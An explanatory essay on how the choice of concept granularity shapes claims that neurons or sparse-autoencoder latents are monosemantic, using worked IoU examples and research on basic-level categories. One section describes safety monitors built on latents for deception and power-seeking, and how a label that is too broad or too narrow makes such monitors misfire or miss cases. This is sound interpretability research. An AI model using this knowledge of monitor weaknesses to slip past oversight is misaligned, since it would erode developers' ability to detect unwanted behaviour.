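# How the choice of concept granularity shapes claims that model components are monosemantic

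## What does it mean for a unit to be monosemantic?

Nobody decides in advance what each part of a neural network will do, so interpretability researchers try to work it out after training. They often start with a single part, look at the inputs that activate it, and give it a label such as "curve", "dog head" or "Korean text". They call the part monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. A "unit" is any part labeled in this way, whether it is a neuron or something researchers have constructed from many neurons.

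### Reading a meaning off a neuron

A neuron is a small calculation. It takes the numbers $x$ that come out of the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant $b$, and in the common form known as ReLU replaces a negative total with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

The result $a$ is the neuron's activation on that input. A neuron with a high activation "fires", and one at zero is inactive. The number does not indicate what the neuron represents, so someone has to assign it a meaning by comparing the inputs that produce high activations with those that do not.

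In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tested whether individual neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, each respond to one kind of input. In an early layer, they found neurons whose most activating pictures all contained curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, at a different orientation for each neuron. Images they generated to increase these neurons' activation also contained curves. When they rotated the pictures, one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also built an artificial curve detector by setting weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original. They still allowed that some rare second kind of input might also activate these neurons.

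Deeper in the same network, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to dog heads in any pose. Earlier neurons handle left-facing and right-facing heads separately, and the later neuron responds to either. Another neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images generated for it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, and the researchers could find no subtle shape common to all of them. This is the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Such neurons make a network hard to follow, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one connection between them could stand for 25 different relations.

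Language models have polysemantic neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

### Superposition

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. It holds that networks represent more features (roughly, properties of the input) than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons. Each feature gets a direction, which is a pattern of activation across many neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Features arranged this way interfere with one another a little, which does little harm when each is rare and two seldom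 occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when features were common, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when they were rare enough.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the smallest case of superposition, in which a single number stores two independent features. Each feature is either present (1) or absent (0), and the number is the first minus the second. A positive value means the first is present, and a negative value means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each occurs on one input in a hundred, both occur together on one input in ten thousand.

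Superposition is a hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic, but a neuron can be polysemantic without it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features each align with a separate neuron, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, with no crowding and no loss of information. Bricken and colleagues give a different example. Suppose a model has one on/off neuron and must predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the neuron that responds to two.

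Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, also disputes the evidence, arguing that much of the field, Cammarata included, misread the classic examples. Cammarata attributes the muddle in InceptionV1's late layers to flaws in its architecture, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. In networks with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, Cammarata finds 99 to 100 percent of last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, some neurons that looked like arbitrary mixtures had a coherent meaning that researchers missed.

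### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions that do not line up with neurons, one can try to find the directions. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the AI company Anthropic. Their SAE has two layers. The encoder takes the model's activations $x$ at one place in the network and computes a value for each entry $i$ of a large dictionary:

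$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

An entry together with its activation $f_i(x)$ is a latent. (Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the line between what the SAE learned and what the model represents.) The decoder gives every latent a direction $d_i$ and tries to rebuild the original activations by adding up the directions of the active latents, each in proportion to its activation, plus a constant $c$:

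$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over many inputs:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss for every active latent and is weighted by $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because the SAE could otherwise reduce it by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to compensate. A good solution reconstructs each activation vector from a few entries of a very large dictionary. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations.

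The case for treating latents as monosemantic follows from superposition. If the model packs many rare features into too few neurons, a dictionary with far more entries than neurons has room to give each feature its own entry, and the penalty discourages using several entries where one would do. For example, one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on both references to the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Bricken and colleagues made the more modest claim that their latents are "a more monosemantic unit of analysis" than neurons.

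The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents, and it has no term for meaning. Latents are labeled afterwards, much as neurons are. A person or another language model reads the texts on which a latent fires and describes what they have in common. These descriptions vary considerably in breadth. Templeton and colleagues put the Golden Gate Bridge latent in the same short list of interpretable examples as one for "transit infrastructure", which covers bridges, tunnels and subway lines. Breadth also depends on dictionary size, since a larger SAE often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent.

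### Why the label matters for safety

Bricken and colleagues hoped that a good decomposition would let people monitor when a particular latent activates in a network, and predictably change the network's behaviour by changing a latent's value. Templeton and colleagues found latents that they associated with deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code, and they changed what the model wrote by manipulating such latents. They also warned against reading much into the existence of these latents, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

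Developers have started to use such tools on current models. Around the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with SAE latents in its alignment assessment, which checked the model for unwanted behaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards nearer-term safety work, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activations. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less.

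A monitor or intervention of this kind relies on the label of the unit it uses. Suppose a developer sets an alarm on a latent labelled "deception". If the latent also fires on con men in novels and on fraud statutes, the alarm will go off constantly over harmless text. If it fires only on one kind of lie, the alarm will miss the others. We need not call the latent polysemantic in either case, because the problem is that the label is broader or narrower than the job requires. Even a well-matched label is not enough. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE latents, reports that in one realistic configuration 77 percent of the latents that matched a concept by correlation were candidates for "acting-on-noise". It advises developers never to trigger an automated action directly from a raw latent activation, and to test a latent separately for monitoring and for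 steering. In five cases, a latent passed one of those tests and scored exactly zero on the other.

### One concept, at what level?

Researchers use several criteria for monosemanticity that do not always agree, but their verbal definitions are similar. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a polysemantic neuron as responding to "multiple unrelated features", and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes it as responding to "many different *unrelated* features" (emphasis in original). *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a monosemantic latent as activating on "a single coherent concept". These definitions work well enough for concepts as different as cats and cars, but they don't specify what counts as a single concept or how different two things must be to count as unrelated.

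If a unit fires only for beagles and huskies, an interpreter who labels units from a list of dog breeds will find two meanings, while one whose list contains "dog" but no breeds will find one. The unit responds to the same pictures in both cases, but the interpreters use different concept vocabularies, the sets of concepts they are willing to use as labels. In particular, the vocabularies differ in granularity, which is how finely they divide the inputs. Concepts of this sort often form a taxonomy, a tree in which "animal" branches into "dog" and other animals, and "dog" branches into "beagle", "husky" and other breeds. Choosing a granularity then means choosing how far down the tree to go.

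A polysemantic neuron responds to unrelated inputs, but "unrelated" does not specify how different the inputs must be. A beagle and a husky are both dogs, a dog and a cat are both animals, and a cat and a car are both physical objects. The well-known neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts has three meanings in a vocabulary of parts and two in a vocabulary of whole objects. Olah and colleagues saw a difficulty here and distinguished polysemantic neurons from "multifaceted" ones, such as the dog-head neuron, which responds to several related cases. But left-facing and right-facing heads count as related because the vocabulary includes "dog head".

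Sometimes the vocabulary lacks the right concept. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. They later interpreted these neurons as simple detectors that probably help find the edges of objects against a blurred background, and named them high-low frequency detectors. Once the vocabulary includes this concept, each of these neurons has one meaning.

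Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, start from a predefined set of concepts that divides all inputs into non-overlapping groups, and count a neuron as monosemantic if only inputs from one group activate it. The set cannot include both "dog" and "beagle", since every beagle is a dog, but both fit their account of a concept as an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise. Someone therefore has to choose the level of granularity before applying the definition. Zhang and Wang include this choice in their formal definition, which applies to a set of concepts "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity", and they note that the evidence for monosemanticity depends on the granularity chosen.

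Elhage and colleagues, who admit that they have no fully satisfactory definition of a feature, lean towards calling something a feature if a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron to it. This would rule out "cat or car" without relying on human words, though they concede that the definition is slightly circular. It doesn't settle whether the feature is dogs or beagles, because a large network might well devote a neuron to each, and both would then qualify. The units that researchers extract also don't have to match human concepts in size. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared SAE-derived units with HowNet, a database in which experts break meanings down into small components. A few units matched a whole component, but more commonly several units from different layers together made up one.

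How much does a researcher's conclusion that a unit is monosemantic depend on the unit itself, and how much on the list of concepts the researcher chose?

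## How can one unit have one meaning or several, depending on the concept list?

We can get much of the answer by counting, without a neural network, if we treat both units and concepts as sets of inputs.

### Units and concepts as sets

An interpreter runs a model on a fixed collection of inputs, say 800 photographs. The photographs that activate a given unit form a set $N$. The concept "dog" also has a set, the photographs that show dogs. A concept vocabulary $V$ is a family of such sets, one for each concept on the interpreter's list. The interpreter labels the unit with the concept whose set in $V$ is closest to $N$.

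"Closest" needs a measure. A common choice for image models, which Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, take over from earlier work, is intersection over union (IoU). It divides the number of inputs that the unit and the concept share by the number that belong to either:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(N, C) = \frac{|N \cap C|}{|N \cup C|}$$

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The unit's fit with the whole vocabulary is the best score that any concept on the list achieves:

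$$\mathrm{fit}(N, V) = \max_{C \in V} \mathrm{IoU}(N, C)$$

On this account, calling a unit monosemantic means claiming that one member of $V$ fits it well, so the claim depends on $V$ as well as on the unit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion from a similar set-up in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* and call polysemanticity "relative to the human vocabulary".

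Reducing a concept to its examples loses information. If the only animals in the photographs are dogs and cats, then "animal", "pet" and "furry thing" pick out the same photographs, and no measure of overlap can determine which concept the unit responds to. The sets also leave out how strongly the unit activates and how the rest of the network uses its output. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five criteria that researchers use, among them that a unit fires on a coherent set of inputs and that it plays a single causal role in the model's computation, which the set argument does not cover.

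### Eight kinds of photograph

Suppose the 800 photographs show eight kinds of thing, 100 of each: beagle, husky, tabby, siamese, sedan, taxi, canoe and ferry. These are the leaves of a small taxonomy. They pair into dog, cat, car and boat, then into animal and vehicle, and finally into a single root concept, "thing".

In this example, unit A fires on every beagle and husky, unit B on every dog and cat, and unit C on every husky and taxi. None of them fires on anything else. The table gives each unit's best IoU at each level and, in brackets, the number of concepts at that level with at least one photograph that activates the unit.

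| Unit | Eight leaf kinds | Dog, cat, car, boat | Animal, vehicle | Thing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (beagle, husky) | 0.5 (2) | 1.0 (1) | 0.5 (1) | 0.25 (1) |
| B (all four animals) | 0.25 (4) | 0.5 (2) | 1.0 (1) | 0.5 (1) |
| C (husky, taxi) | 0.5 (2) | 0.33 (2) | 0.2 (2) | 0.25 (1) |

For example, C and "dog" share the 100 photographs of huskies. Their union contains 300 photographs of beagles, huskies and taxis, so their IoU is 100/300. The IoU of C and "animal" is 100/500.

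Leaf labels alone can't distinguish A from C, because each unit fires on two concepts, with half of its photographs from each. A flat list of eight names doesn't show that a husky is more like a beagle than like a taxi. An interpreter using this list must call both units polysemantic or neither, and B looks more polysemantic than either.

One level up, the label "dog" fits A perfectly. At the next level, "animal" fits B but is too broad for A. The fit for C gets worse at each level, because each broader label includes more photographs that don't activate it.

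The bracketed counts sometimes lead to a different conclusion from the IoU. Yan and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if only one group of inputs activates it. This definition depends on the count, so it makes A monosemantic in a vocabulary of "animal" and "vehicle", although "animal" is a poor description of a unit that ignores cats. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter sign of polysemanticity, which is that a neuron covers all of two separate concepts that the interpreter regards as unrelated. When the concepts are the leaves, C qualifies because it covers every husky and every taxi. When they are dogs, cats, cars and boats, C no longer qualifies because it covers only half the dogs and half the cars, though it would be odd to conclude that it has become purer.

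Which concept fits a unit best also depends on the measure of fit. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) imagine a neuron that fires on pets and test it with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. What they call recall, the share of active pictures that show the concept, is perfect for both "pet" and "animal". What they call precision, the share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron, is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet". Only "pet" gets an IoU of 1, ahead of "dog" at 0.67 and "animal" at 0.5. They also tested 18 metrics by randomly removing half of a concept's labels or adding as many again, and IoU was one of five whose scores reliably fell in both tests.

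Even so, an IoU does not show whether a wrong label is too narrow or too broad. For unit A, "beagle" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad, but both score 0.5. The score also depends on the mix of photographs. With 900 huskies, 100 beagles and 100 taxis, both A and C would score 0.9 for "husky", and an interpreter using a threshold of 0.8 would call both monosemantic husky detectors.

### Two vocabularies that make the question empty

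If the interpreter is free to choose any vocabulary at all, it is easy to get whatever verdict one wants.

The coarsest concept list contains only "thing". Every unit then matches exactly one concept, so counting concepts per unit makes every unit monosemantic. Requiring a high IoU helps, since A and C score only 0.25 and B scores 0.5. But a unit that fires on all 800 photographs would score a perfect 1.0, and we could learn nothing from its activation about which photograph the network was processing.

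The opposite extreme is to admit every combination of leaf kinds. Our taxonomy has 15 concepts, but its eight leaf kinds can be combined in 255 ways. One of these combinations, "husky or taxi", fits C perfectly, and any other unit that fires on whole kinds also has a combination that fits it perfectly. If we also admit every set of individual photographs, then every unit that ever fires has a perfect label, including one that fires at random. A high IoU is then no evidence that a unit has one meaning, because the interpreter can always build a concept to match the unit.

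Counting the concepts that two kinds share in this vocabulary doesn't show how related they are either, because every pair shares the same number. Of the 255 combinations, 64 include both husky and beagle, and 64 include both husky and taxi. Huskies resemble beagles more than taxis only if we leave some combinations out or give them less weight.

A claim of monosemanticity needs both a measure of how well a concept fits the unit and a limit on which concepts are allowed. Without the limit, the measure is trivial to satisfy.

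### Which concepts should be admissible?

*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* states an assumption behind much work on sparse autoencoders, that every variable a network represents has a single meaning in a good description. This leaves open what makes a description good.

Preferring short labels is sensible, but it presupposes that someone has already picked the right basic concepts. Mu and Andreas let labels combine concepts from a fixed list using AND, OR and NOT, with a cap on the length of the formula. If our list contains only the eight leaves, a cap of one name rules out both "husky or taxi" and "beagle or husky". With a cap of two names, A and C both get perfect labels, but B, which needs four, does not. Length separates A from C only when "dog" is already a single item on the list, and an interpreter who coined a word for "husky or taxi" would have an equally short label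 for C. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* doesn't include brevity in its definition of monosemanticity. The two criteria it keeps are that the unit maps onto a single causally relevant variable, and that breaking it down further does not improve the explanation "at the chosen level of grain".

Requiring a common word would exclude coinages. *VISIR* (2019), which describes a system for refining image labels, uses a similar rule to choose broader terms. For "ant" it keeps "insect" and drops "hymenopteran", because it discards words with few Google results. Applying such a rule to units assumes that networks divide the world roughly where everyday speakers do. That would be a bad assumption for the high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1, which had no common name until researchers gave them one. Common words can also be ambiguous. *VISIR* points out that a "punching bag" may be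 gym equipment or a person on whom someone vents anger, so a unit that fired for both would have one familiar label but two meanings.

This problem goes away if the list contains meanings instead of words. WordNet, a large database of English that interpretability researchers often use, is organised this way. *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (2025) explains that WordNet links noun meanings by the relation "an X is a kind of Y", up to the root, "entity". An interpreter can then accept only nodes of this taxonomy as concepts, which rules out "husky or taxi" because no node covers exactly those two kinds.

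The interpreter doesn't have to choose one level of the taxonomy, such as breeds or species, in advance. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user supply separate concept lists for different granularities, and their algorithm can search all of them for the label with the best IoU. Searching all 15 nodes of our tree separates A and B from C, as we wanted. A scores 1.0 at "dog" and B scores 1.0 at "animal", while C never scores above 0.5.

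A taxonomy also lets us measure how spread out a unit is. The lowest common ancestor of two items is the most specific concept that covers both. For beagle and husky it is "dog", for husky and siamese it is "animal", and for husky and taxi it is "thing". We can find the lowest common ancestor of all the kinds that activate a unit, then check how much of that ancestor the unit covers. A covers all of "dog", B covers all of "animal", and C covers a quarter of "thing". The measure is fragile. If A misfires on a single canoe, its lowest common ancestor changes from "dog" to "thing", although its IoU with "dog" is still 200/201. An interpreter would have to ignore kinds that make up only a tiny share of a unit's activity.

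The larger weakness is that someone has to build the taxonomy, and real ones are much less tidy than ours. *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies* found that WordNet's "animal" has immediate subtypes such as chordates and larvae alongside roles such as work animals and prey, so two concepts at the same depth may not be equally specific. An item can also have several parents. In the network that *Inferring knowledge from a large semantic network* describes, "seller" and "florist" have two nearest common ancestors, one for persons and one for selling. *Enhancing user creativity* (2021) selects a single common ancestor from WordNet by preferring the deepest candidate and breaking any remaining tie by lowest entry number. That tie-break is fine for computation but has nothing to do with meaning. Some obvious groupings are also missing. La Rosa and Gilpin tried to use WordNet to merge labels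 that differed only in granularity, and could not merge "cushion" with "pillow".

Concepts can also be grouped without a taxonomy, by requiring that a concept's members resemble one another. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) describes a version of this that compares a neuron's candidate labels using CLIP, a model that represents texts and images as vectors in a shared space. If the cosine similarity of the labels' vectors exceeds 0.81, the method keeps only the top label. Otherwise, it lets the neuron have several. This might well merge "beagle" and "husky" while keeping "husky" and "taxi" apart, but the result depends on how CLIP represents the labels and on the choice of threshold. A low enough threshold would merge dogs with cats, and a high enough one would split the breeds.

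The same issue arises when researchers group a unit's inputs by similarity instead of grouping the labels. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) embeds the texts that strongly activate a unit, sorts them into a number of clusters that the researcher chooses beforehand, and labels each cluster. With two clusters, our example would presumably give beagles and huskies for A, and huskies and taxis for C. Both units would have two clusters, so any evidence that C is more mixed would have to come from how far apart its clusters are.

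Most of these restrictions can separate A from C, and none is arbitrary, but they all rely on a judgement about which things belong together. That judgement may come from an existing list, everyday speech, the compilers of a dictionary or another model. Psychologists have evidence that people prefer some levels of a taxonomy to others, which might justify one choice over another for human readers.

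### Three kinds of mismatch

When a label fits badly, the remedy depends on how the unit and the label differ.

If we label unit A "beagle", the unit is broader than its label, because it also fires on huskies. A coarser concept list fixes this, since "dog" covers all of the photographs that activate the unit and none of the others. In this case, the verdict "polysemantic" was a product of the list. But relabelling A doesn't make it more discriminating, and we still can't tell from its activation which breed is in the picture.

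A unit can also be narrower than its label. A unit labelled "dog" that fires only on huskies has an IoU of 0.5. It responds to just one concept at that level, so counting concepts would not reveal the problem, but anyone who used it to find dogs would miss every beagle. A finer vocabulary would correct the label, but the unit would still miss other dogs. Testing the unit on things closely related to those that activate it helps detect this mismatch. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) gives the example of a neuron that might represent golden retrievers. Inactivity on pembrokes, another breed of dog, is stronger evidence for that interpretation than inactivity on random images.

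Even the leaves of our tree can be too broad. If a unit fires on huskies only when there is snow, no node fits it, and the interpreter has to add a qualified concept. Mu and Andreas found such cases when they inspected 128 neurons of an image classifier alongside each neuron's formula. They judged that 88 had a meaningful interpretation, which for 10 of them was a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water or rivers that are not blue.

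Unit C is a different problem because it spans distant branches, though it is easy to confuse with A if we look at only one label. Oikarinen and colleagues classify a label that names just one of a polysemantic neuron's concepts as too specific, just as "black cat" is too specific for a neuron that fires on all cats. That criticism of the label is fair, since it leaves out active inputs in both cases. The difference appears when we broaden the label. If we go from "beagle" to "dog" for unit A, the share of active photographs that the label covers rises from half to all. If we go from "husky" to "dog" to "animal" for unit C, the label still covers only half of the active photographs, and the share of the label's photographs that activate the unit falls from all to half to a quarter. The only label that covers both halves of C is "thing", which also covers everything else.

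The distance between concepts is a matter of degree. A unit for huskies and siamese cats would have a fit of at most 0.5 with any node in the tree. But the lowest common ancestor of the two concepts would be "animal", so people could reasonably disagree about whether the unit's two meanings are unrelated.

No choice of level within the tree makes C monosemantic, but a concept from outside the tree might, which makes it harder to say that a unit is polysemantic in itself. Mu and Andreas judged 40 of 128 neurons to be polysemantic and the other 88 to be meaningful. Of those 88, 28 had formulas whose words seemed unrelated. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the pictures showed that the neuron was responding to vertical rails, for which the data set had no label. Zhang and colleagues report that Cammarata makes the same kind of argument about the famous cat-and-car neuron,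 reading it as a detector of a shape that cats and cars share.

A missing concept can also lie between two levels of the list. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B, using the first letters of tokens as concepts. For each letter, they looked at the latents that were active on at least 70 percent of the tokens beginning with it, and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. Only 5 percent of the chosen latents roughly matched their letter. Most were broader, and the one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues think the SAEs learned something like "the letter near the start", but they could not define the concept exactly. A rule they wrote for "b" had an F1 score (where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.93 on held-out tokens and only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

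That last test suggests how to tell a real unifying concept from a list of exceptions. "Husky or taxi" fits C perfectly on our 800 photographs, but for any new kind of object it predicts only that C won't fire. If C instead detects a two-tone pattern that huskies and taxis share, it should also fire on other objects with that pattern, and it should stop firing on a taxi painted a single colour. If both predictions hold, the vocabulary was missing a concept. If they fail, we still have no single concept that covers both of the things C fires on.

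## At what level do people prefer to name things?

An interpreter choosing "beagle", "dog" or "animal" as a label makes the same kind of choice people make whenever they name something. Brown (1958), in *How Shall a Thing Be Called?*, points out that the dog on the lawn is also a boxer, a quadruped, an animate being and, to its owners, Prince. All these names are correct, but adults naming things for children choose among them quite uniformly. They say "dog" or "Prince", less often "boxer", and almost never "quadruped".

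According to Brown, the usual name for a thing is at the "level of usual utility", where it groups things that people treat alike. One dime buys as much as another and less than a quarter, so we call it a dime. A family calls its own dog Prince because it treats that dog as unique, which strangers have no reason to do. Some parents call every coin "money" when a child is too young to shop, because a child that age should keep all coins out of their mouth, whatever the coins are worth. People don't simply prefer short, common words, since adults call a pineapple a "pineapple" even though "fruit" is shorter and more common. Counting how often people use each name for pineapples in particular would only restate the preference.

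### The basic level

Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) investigated this observation through a series of experiments in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*. They argued that the preferred level, which they named the basic level, partly reflects how attributes cluster in the world. For example, creatures with feathers are more likely than creatures with fur to have wings. On their account, the basic level should be the broadest level at which members of a category still have a lot in common.

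They chose nine taxonomies with three levels each, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair, which gave them 90 names. In the first experiment, 200 students had 90 seconds per name to list attributes of the object. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it. In the second experiment, students described the body movements they make when using each object. A movement counted if at least four students put it at the same point in the same activity. The table shows the number of shared attributes and movements at the broad level, and the average numbers at the middle and narrow levels.

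| Taxonomy | Attributes (broad, middle, narrow) | Movements (broad, middle, narrow) |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, pants, Levis | 3, 10.0, 12.0 | 2, 19.0, 19.2 |
| Furniture, chair, kitchen chair | 3, 9.0, 10.3 | 1, 11.7, 12.3 |
| Vehicle, car, sports car | 4, 8.7, 11.2 | 1, 18.0, 18.2 |

Most of the gain comes between the broad and middle levels. People don't use all furniture the same way, but they sit down on a kitchen chair much as they do on any other chair. The pattern was different for trees, fish and birds. Students listed 11 attributes for "bird" and only 14.7 on average for kinds such as "eagle", so "bird" itself looked like the basic level.

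In a third experiment, which used no words, Rosch and colleagues traced the outlines of 64 pictured objects, four of each of 16 kinds, such as shirts, cars and cats. They scaled pairs of outlines to the same area, laid one over the other, and divided the area the two shared by the area they didn't. (If this ratio is $r$, the IoU of the two shapes is $r/(1+r)$.) In 15 of 16 comparisons, objects of the same kind overlapped more than objects that shared only a broad category, such as a shirt and a shoe. Narrowing the category by one more level usually increased the overlap again, but by less.

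When students wrote names under pictures of the 54 narrowest items, they used the basic level in 1,595 of 1,618 answers. Some students saw all 54 pictures at once, including two kinds of guitar, so only the narrow names could distinguish every picture. They still gave basic names in 530 of 540 answers. Not knowing the other names doesn't explain much of this, because other students from the same population had little trouble matching the broader and narrower names to the pictures, apart from some trees and fish.

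Rosch and colleagues timed 45 students as they heard a name, saw a photograph half a second later, and pressed a key to indicate whether the two matched. When the name was correct, responses averaged 535 milliseconds at the basic level, 591 at the broad level and 659 at the narrow level. Rosch and colleagues concluded that people first recognise an object as a chair, and only then work out that it is furniture or a kitchen chair.

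These results agree closely, partly because of how the material was chosen. Rosch and colleagues kept only objects for which all five judges named the same broader category, and they left out "animal" and "food" as too ambiguous or too entangled with other categories. A researcher labelling the units of a neural network can't leave out such cases.

### Why one level wins

Rosch and colleagues proposed that basic categories have the highest cue validity. The cue validity of a feature $f$ for a category $c$ is $P(c \mid f)$, the probability that something with the feature belongs to the category, such as the probability that a thing with wings is a bird. Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, repeat an objection. Every bird is an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird, and in general no category has higher cue validity than the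 broadest one. Rosch and colleagues had noticed the problem and replied that the cue validity of a whole category is not a true probability, but they gave no formula that avoids the problem.

Reversing the probability doesn't help, because $P(f \mid c)$, the probability that a member of the category has the feature, tends to favour the narrowest category. For example, a robin is more likely to be able to fly than a bird in general, since some birds can't.

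Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, proposed a measure called category utility, which can peak in the middle. It is based on a guessing game. Suppose you must guess whether an unseen object has feature $f$, and you guess "yes" as often as the feature occurs. You say "yes" with probability $P(f)$, and the object has the feature with probability $P(f)$, so you correctly guess that it is present with probability $P(f)^2$. If someone tells you that the object belongs to $c$, this rises or falls to $P(f \mid c)^2$. You get that message only when the object is in $c$, which happens with probability $P(c)$. Adding up the change over all features gives

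$$CU(c) = P(c)\left[\sum_f P(f \mid c)^2 - \sum_f P(f)^2\right]$$

We can try this on the earlier example of 800 photographs, split evenly among eight kinds of animal and vehicle. We invent 22 features, each shared by all members of one category and found in nothing else. "Animal" and "vehicle" get one feature each, "dog", "cat", "car" and "boat" get three each, and the eight narrow kinds get one each.

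A dog feature such as barking then has probability 1/4 over the whole collection. Summing the squares for all 22 features gives

$$\sum_f P(f)^2 = 2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + 12\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 + 8\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\right)^2 = 1.375$$

If we learn that a photograph shows a dog, the animal feature and the three dog features become certain and contribute 4 to the first sum in the formula. The beagle and husky features each have probability 1/2 and together contribute 0.5. The same steps give the other rows, and by symmetry every category at a given level has the same score.

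| Category | $P(c)$ | $\sum_f P(f \mid c)^2$ | Minus 1.375 | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle | 1/8 | 5.0 | 3.625 | 0.45 |
| Dog | 1/4 | 4.5 | 3.125 | 0.78 |
| Animal | 1/2 | 2.75 | 1.375 | 0.69 |
| Thing | 1 | 1.375 | 0 | 0 |

"Beagle" allows slightly better guesses than "dog" but applies to half as many photographs. "Animal" applies to twice as many as "dog" but allows much worse guesses.

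The middle level scores highest here because we gave it the most features. If every category had one feature of its own, "animal" would score highest, by 0.44 to 0.41. The scores also depend on which photographs are in the collection. If we keep the original features but only the 200 dog photographs, "dog" scores zero, because it no longer distinguishes one photograph from another, and "beagle" scores 0.25.

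Corter and Gluck found the same sensitivity in real data. They used features that people had listed for fruit, furniture and musical instruments, and the basic level had the highest category utility in all three. For fruit, the basic level averaged 1.13, against 0.69 for narrower kinds such as McIntosh apples. But the broad category was the whole population in each analysis, so it had to score zero. When they added an imaginary contrasting category to the population, "fruit" scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grapes".

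Hoffmann and Ziessler ran a better test, which Corter and Gluck reanalysed. People learned invented names for eight drawings at three levels of a hierarchy. The hierarchy had three versions, which differed in how the drawings shared outlines and inner symbols. People were quickest at the top level in one version, the middle in another and the bottom in the third. Category utility was highest at the level where people were quickest in two versions, and tied between the top and middle levels in the other. Every version had the same number of levels, and nobody had used the names before, so the distribution of features must have moved the preferred level.

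### When the preferred level moves

Tanaka and Taylor (1991), in *Object Categories and Expertise*, tested people who had at least ten years' experience with either dogs or birds. When dog experts were tested on birds, and bird experts on dogs, they behaved like the students Rosch tested. They listed many more new attributes for the basic category than for narrower ones, and gave basic names to 76 percent of the pictures. In their own field, they listed almost as many new attributes for "robin" or "beagle" as for "bird" or "dog", and recognised the narrow category as quickly as the basic one.

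However, the bird experts used narrow names more often than the dog experts did, for 74 percent of bird pictures compared with 40 percent of dog pictures. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that the point of birdwatching is to identify species, whereas dog experts mostly train, groom and breed dogs of one or two breeds. This fits Brown's idea that people name things according to how they use them, and it implies that knowledge alone doesn't determine how narrow a name they choose.

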